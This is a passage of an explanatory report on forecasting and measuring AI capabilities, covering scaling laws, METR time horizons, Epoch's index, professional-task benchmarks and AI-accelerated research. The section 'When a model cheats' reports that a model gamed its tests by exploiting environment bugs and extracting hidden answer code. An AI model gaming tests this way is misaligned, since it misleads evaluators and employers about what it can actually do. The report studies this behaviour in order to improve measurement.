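where C is the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted constants. If β₁ is 1.5 and β₂ is 6, showing the model a quarter of the solution is worth as much as ten times the compute. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, the researchers put in its compute and set H to zero. Their full formula also allows for a minimum score and a ceiling.

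In the version with a stronger model, the formula was fitted to Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP and predicted the GSM8K score of the 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. Across several model families and harder tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In one extreme case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% on AIME for a larger model that scored 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

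Random seeds mattered here as well. When van Adrichem and colleagues averaged over several seeds for most model sizes, their Delphi forecasts were off by 3.3 points on average. When they used only the seeds in the original Delphi series, which had one seed for most sizes, the error was 10.2 points.

The researchers made these forecasts after the large models existed, and they needed worked solutions for every question. Still, the forecasts are the best evidence so far against Wei and colleagues' 2022 inference that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

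### Equal loss, similar abilities

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally well once they reached the same loss. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this holds, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. The researchers changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the relation between loss on ordinary text and loss on test answers shifted. Changing the training text shifted it substantially. It shifted little when they changed the tokenizer or the model's size, or replaced the usual design with Mamba, which processes text very differently.

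Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models trained on the same text to the same loss have the same abilities, even when nobody can predict what those abilities will be. For example, if two models with different designs are trained on the same text and both reach a loss of 2.1, testing one shows roughly what the other can do. But if no model has yet reached 1.9, researchers may not know what a model with that loss can do, only that two such models trained on the same text would probably have similar abilities.

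The reason for this is not settled. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that the common designs may reach similar solutions when trained on the same data. If models learn the patterns in a text in roughly the same order, as Michaud and colleagues' theory of separate skills implies, models with equal average loss should have learned roughly the same things. But a model trained mostly on novels and one trained mostly on code could have the same loss on a mixed sample and be good at different things.

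The rule has exceptions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than accuracy. On one set of hard science questions, a Mamba model's loss improved along a neat curve while its accuracy never rose above guessing. Zhao and colleagues' seed experiments also suggest that two models with the same loss can differ on a skill that both can only just learn.

The rule lets developers compare two designs by loss alone, without testing every ability. But small models need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues found an accurate scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters only after trying 256 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size. With 16 combinations, they could not estimate one reliably. Even after thorough tuning, separate estimates agreed near the data but diverged further from it.

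### After post-training

Pretraining loss does not reflect what developers do to a model afterwards. A formula based on it would have predicted the same AIME score for DeepSeek's model before and after reinforcement learning, even though the training greatly improved that score.

In the proxy-metrics study, loss on ordinary web text was a weak guide to how reasoning models ranked on hard tests. Across 18 models from six families, the ranking by loss had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by score on six tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The best combination of proxies reached 0.81. Post-training may not explain all of the weak correlation, because the families also differed in their training text.

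In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to predict the best scores that post-training can achieve. They collected scores for thousands of released models on six benchmarks and fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, they put this limit at 83% for following instructions and 54% for hard maths problems.

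Zhang and colleagues tested the limits by fitting them to models from one period and checking them on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But a 2-point miss can mean that 4% of models beat the limit instead of 2%. A single limit that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The researchers also tested only amounts of compute they had already seen, so the method predicts later models but not larger ones.

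The estimated limit for maths kept rising, from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end for models with 13 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on maths and following instructions. A forecast from pretraining compute is therefore more likely to be right about how many facts an AI tutor knows than about how well it reasons through a problem.

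### Averages, single tasks and untested abilities

Averages are the easiest results to predict, especially average loss on ordinary text. But a smooth overall trend can hide differences between groups. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models to track how performance gaps between kinds of test data change with scale. For example, an AI tutor's overall score could rise as forecast while pupils who write in a less common dialect benefit much less than others.

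Developers can now often predict a large model's score on a single known task to within a few points, provided that they keep the training text and method much the same and have enough small models to measure. A school or a regulator usually has neither the small models nor the details of the training. Extrapolating from the release dates of public models requires less inside information, but it forecasts progress over time rather than the score of a particular model. Nearly all the successful forecasts concern questions with a known answer, and none predicts how well a model will comfort a lonely person or notice that a pupil has stopped trying.

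No method yet predicts an ability that nobody has thought to test. Scaling formulas need a set of scored questions, and hints and proxies also need worked solutions. Comparing a new model with an older one that has the same loss offers some reassurance, but only if someone has tested the older model thoroughly. The first model to reach a lower loss has no older model to compare it with, so its developer has to look for unexpected abilities after training.

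## Frontier models from 2023 to 2026: steady trends and jumps

Companies rarely publish the size, training text or compute of their best models, so outsiders can't draw a scaling curve like the one OpenAI drew for GPT-3. They can still test each model when it comes out and plot its score against its release date. Two such charts have become especially influential. One tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, and the other combines many benchmarks into a single score.

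### Difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the first measure, the 50% time horizon, in March 2025. A team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

To measure how long tasks take, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average, but they start each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone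 who already knew the project would probably be faster.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. For an invented model with a horizon of two hours and k equal to 1, the curve gives:

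| Human time for the task | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours | 8 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 94% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 6% |

This model's 80% horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon length, rather than being about 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

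### Doubling times

The first five rows of this table come from METR's January 2026 update, which based its estimates on 228 tasks, up from 170. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
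| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

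From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in just over three years. METR's January estimates of the doubling time depend heavily on the starting date:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models hadn't changed. METR says the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

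### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If the estimate depended only on these five tasks, each took exactly 16 hours, and k was 1, a model that solved two would have a horizon of 10.7 hours, and one that solved three would have a horizon of 24 hours.

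The human times are also weakest for long tasks. METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the others. The statistical method starts to matter more as well. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. (The January figures in the table predate this correction.)

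By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. Its chart shows that the later models are clearly better than the earlier ones, but it can't show whether one of them has a horizon of 20 hours or 50.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI produces the other measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones get nearly everything right. Epoch therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that it can compare models even if they were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

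The method comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program looks for the values that best fit all the results at once. The general index applies the same idea to scores on whole benchmarks.

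Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one. If a is 1 for both, the hard benchmark is 2 units harder. Now suppose a second model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and a third scores 50% on the hard one. The second model is 1 unit less able than the third, even though the two have no benchmark in common.

The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of 10 points is therefore half the difference between the two models.

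### A jump and a faster trend

Epoch used this index, METR's time horizons and two other measures to test whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the four measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. For time horizons, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast.

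In Epoch AI's latest figures, based on data from September 2026, the best reasoning models gain 14 points a year and the best models without reasoning gain 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their trend line started at about 137, while the line for other models was at about 133. The difference of nearly 5 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the slower rate.

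The index and the time horizons seem to agree fairly well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that 5 points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days, close to METR's figure since 2023. But the rule was derived from models in METR's sample, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

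Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is an obvious possible cause, but the timing isn't enough to confirm it. Around the same time, developers also began to use more computing power for each answer and to have models write out their reasoning. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the acceleration of the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model appeared, and the acceleration of METR's horizons in October 2024. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the two straight lines, so the data don't show exactly when or how abruptly the change happened.

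The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers, so they may be a poor guide to how fast models are improving as companions or advisers.

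### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines the public evidence for each skill.

Epoch combined about 15 security benchmarks into an index of how well models exploit flaws, similar to its general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

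Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models. Epoch attributes this to some early comparisons having used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and to several benchmarks being so easy for both models that neither could score much higher. A benchmark can hide a jump if it is too easy, or make steady progress look like a jump if it is too hard.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

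The scoring rule again affects how large the advance in the simulation looks. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model completed it at all, which looks like a new ability. It also completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which looks like a substantial improvement. Defenders have reason to care about both results, although the simulated network had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms.

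The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so the organisations may have found more flaws simply because they searched harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

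Epoch concludes that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. No public benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to measure that advantage.

A jump in one field may barely affect a general index. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later, scored 162.5 on Epoch's general index, only 0.5 points above the trend line for that date.

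### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

A trend can also steepen because AI helps build the next models. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, in which it interviewed staff and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimates.

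METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

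When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. These results probably don't show that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI assistance Anthropic would progress at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice. METR called the figure substantially uncertain and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So far, AI has mostly assisted human researchers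 and done little fully autonomous work.

In informal polls, staff gave much higher estimates, of up to 12 times as fast with the latest model, but METR treated these as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The answers were hasty, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

Other explanations remain possible. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that growing spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's data and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fitted quite well. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in slope, but with data from only a few models, it is hard to tell a large jump with a slightly steeper slope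 from a small jump with a much steeper one.

Outsiders can't check the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He also wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much.

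So the public has to rely on METR's judgement for much of this. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was willing to criticise the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

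### Criticisms of the METR chart

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His first objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them automatically, none require working with anyone else, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness", and no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half.

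METR accepts much of this. It says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's eight-hour day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, for instance, estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take two to four hours, so their horizon on that work was a few hours at most. The 30% figure is old, though, since the best model in METR's original study had a horizon of under an hour.

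METR broadened its set of tasks in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks. But when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

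Witkin thinks the way METR collected the human times is a much bigger problem. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 of its tasks, or about three per task, by people recruited mainly through METR's professional network. METR paid them by the hour, which he thinks encouraged them to work slowly, but it also paid bonuses for success and speed. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $75 an hour would get $75 for taking an extra hour but could lose the $300 bonus for the fastest person.

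Errors in the human times affect the level of the chart more than its slope. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon should be half as long, and models would reach any given horizon one doubling time later, but the doubling time would be the same. The slope would be wrong if the percentage error grew with the length of the task, and METR has the fewest measured times for the longest tasks. Witkin's point about memorisation is also serious, because about a third of the tasks in the main collection have public solutions that models may have seen in training.

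Other critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, object that the 50% bar is too low, since an accountant who got half the tax returns wrong would lose their clients. METR also reports 80% horizons, which grow at a similar rate but are much shorter. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the logistic curve also held at higher success rates, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure reliability at that level. Megan Kinniment of METR acknowledged in an interview with IEEE Spectrum that longer tasks usually need higher reliability to be useful.

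The bar matters less when someone can easily check the result. A programmer, for example, can test an agent's code and try again if it fails.

### When a model cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts.

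| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of the figures robust. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Excluding cheating attempts removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

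METR had to use other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that it was not far beyond the best existing models. Epoch's index supports this, with scores of 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. But if evaluators use the trend to interpret an unclear result, they can't also use that result to test the trend.

The cheating also matters for the role of co-worker, because an employer that gives an agent a long task wants it done within the rules. A score that counts passing results obtained by cheating as successes would overstate how much of this work the employer can delegate.

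### What dates can show about emergence

The charts firmly support the simplest claim about emergence, that models in 2026 complete tasks no model could complete in 2023. But a chart of release dates can't show what produced an ability, because each new model may differ from the last in size, training text, post-training and the computing power it uses per answer. The controlled experiments with small models change one thing at a time, and nobody outside the companies can do that with frontier models.

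This limits how far anyone can extend the lines. Suppose a third of recent progress came from larger pretraining runs, a third from reinforcement learning and a third from longer reasoning. If suitable problems for reinforcement learning ran out, progress would slow by about a third, and no one could have predicted this from the earlier chart. Progress can also speed up unexpectedly, as it did in 2024. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. By March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought this estimate was much too low.

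Single abilities can change suddenly even when the overall trend is smooth. The time horizon summarises success on many tasks, just as the pretraining loss averages over many predictions. Among tasks of a given length, GPT-5 always solved some and always failed others, so a later model might always solve a task that GPT-5 never solved, even if the overall horizon rose steadily.

Gaps between releases can also create apparent jumps. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice the horizon, but outsiders didn't see the versions in between. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated attack when the AI Security Institute first tested it. Epoch cites a result from the same institute in which the April version completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

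The size of a jump depends on how it is measured. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where one degree is always the same increase in temperature. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the time horizon grew by less than an hour, but that was a 17-fold increase. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, it grew by almost seven hours, but only a little more than doubled. Both comparisons are correct, so a researcher could use the hours added to argue that progress is speeding up, or the ratios to argue that it is slowing down.

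For social roles, the bigger gap is in what the charts measure. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but the time horizons differ widely, so a model that can do a day's programming may manage only minutes of other work. Tutoring is also hard to describe as a single long task. A year with a pupil is hundreds of short exchanges, and the tutor has to remember what went wrong last week and notice when the pupil is losing interest.

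## Tests against professionals: ability, reliability and cost

A time horizon doesn't show whether an employer would accept a model's work. To find out, researchers can give a model and a professional the same job and have people compare the results. Two large benchmarks from autumn 2025 do this. The best model now does at least as well as the professional about three times in four on GDPval, but about one time in six on the Remote Labor Index.

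### Office work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, from compliance officers and social workers to film editors and estate agents. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience.

The tasks produce ordinary work files, such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field grades each of the 1,320 tasks by looking at the task and two unlabelled files, one from the model and one from a professional. The expert either picks the better file or declares a tie.

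In the first results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in nearly half of the tasks, according to The Decoder. In updated results from 2026, the best model met that standard in roughly 74% of tasks, and several others did so in more than 50%.

These figures include ties, so parity is slightly above 50%. If a model and a professional were equally good and experts declared a tie 10% of the time, the model would score 55%. A ranking also doesn't show how bad the losing file was. A dull report and a report with an invented sales figure both count as one loss, but only the second could get somebody fired. Appearance may also affect the rankings, since OpenAI found that Claude stood out for looks and formatting while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy.

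### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI took their tasks from the freelance market instead. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, which together were worth more than $140,000 and took over 6,000 hours of work. According to Scale AI, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. The company chose freelance work because each project comes with a clear brief, a price and a finished product.

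An agent gets the client's brief and files and must complete the whole project. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, or six projects out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is 38 projects. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, puts the top score in July at 16.1%.)

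Better models account for only part of this rise. The Center also gave the newer agents stronger software and added a second agent that criticises each piece of work until it approves it or the money runs out. The Center says this critic improves the results.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | 3D models, architecture, video, audio, data analysis, web apps |
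| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Graders | Experts who compare unlabelled files | Evaluators who judge as a paying client would |
| Best result at least as good as the professional's | about 74% | 15.8% |

Both scores count work at least as good as a professional's, so the counting rule can't explain much of the difference. The kind of work probably explains more, because a language model can write most of a GDPval answer as text or code, while many of the freelance projects require it to operate graphical software and notice when something looks wrong.

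One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional.

The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so project length does not explain the agents' results. Agents can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, but they fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a game as it runs. METR's time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they don't work for this mixture of jobs.

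Even a perfect score on both benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over the occupations they cover. Brand and Burnham's main objection in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) is that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. At work, somebody first has to find out what the client wants, and the answer may change halfway through. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) adds that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job was done well, and that employers struggle to judge even human workers on work that lasts for months.

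Progress on a broad range of tasks looks more gradual than the best-known emergence graphs suggest. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from American job descriptions. They found little evidence of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks. Most progress was a "rising tide" across many tasks at once. They included only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so the result doesn't cover tasks such as making 3D models and videos, at which agents still mostly fail.

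### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has studied the tasks that its own researchers give agents during a normal day, rather than tasks chosen in advance for a benchmark. In November 2026, it estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

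These figures come from real work, but they are less exact than a benchmark score. Nobody timed a person on the same tasks, so the hours are estimates. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with an uncertain outcome. The company also warned in November that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). If researchers have learned to stop delegating tasks that agents will fail, the success rate would rise even without any improvement in the model.

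The agents contribute less to ideas. Infobae reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their central ideas.

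### Do these data refute the METR chart?

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* mainly compares charts of AI capability with the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside AI companies. He puts this length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Projecting from Epoch's index to METR's time horizons gives figures 33 and 41 times as long. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

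Part of the gap comes from what Naam compares. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours, but that is a projection for newer models. The METR chart he uses ends at about four hours, for Mythos Preview. METR's times are also for newcomers to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold, which is less than two doublings.

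His point about slow growth is harder to dismiss. The figures in the table come from fitting the kind of logistic curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with task lengths set at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | about 50 minutes | about 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | about 2¼ hours | about 16 minutes |

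This is a crude calculation from two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far beyond the data. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure for impossible tasks and faulty tools. But the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not far from METR's long-run trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changes.

A mixture of easy and hard kinds of work could produce this pattern. If agents lack the access or judgement needed for a third of the tasks at every length, their success rate can't exceed 67%, even on one-minute tasks. They would then have no 80% horizon, however good they became at the other two-thirds.

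So Naam is right that a horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks doesn't mean a manager can hand over two days of office work. His data are weaker evidence against the trend itself, because ability on real tasks also seems to be growing exponentially. Reliability across a whole job is growing much more slowly, and it matters more for filling a role.

### Diagnosis in a simulation

In a study Microsoft published in the journal *Science* in October 2026, its AI system, MAI-DxO, diagnosed simulated cases far more accurately than generalist doctors. Both asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

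Simulated patients answer the questions and take the tests they are given, but real patients may forget a symptom, play down how much they drink or refuse a scan. Doctors also examine the body, notice when someone looks worse than they claim, and decide whether it is safe to wait a week, a decision for which they are accountable.

The very hard cases make the doctors look worse than they would in practice, where a generalist can refer a puzzling patient to a specialist. They also can't show how often a system would send healthy people for needless tests, since every patient has something unusual. The study is good evidence that AI could advise a doctor who is stuck, but an AI system that sees patients alone would have to cope with everything the simulation leaves out.

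### Right once or right every time

A single test score also hides inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and had 18 models attempt them repeatedly.

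The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a family. One of the other models scored only 18.6% on this stricter measure. Nearly every model could solve nearly every family at least some of the time, so most of these failures came from inconsistency rather than a missing ability.

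Some of the drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, are all right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so ordinary easy questions should cause fewer errors. People also sometimes make mistakes on tasks that most people can do.

The exam is more informative about weak spots. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. An AI maths tutor might therefore explain an equation well but misread the pupil's graph, and letting it think for longer may not help.

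### A job of fifty steps

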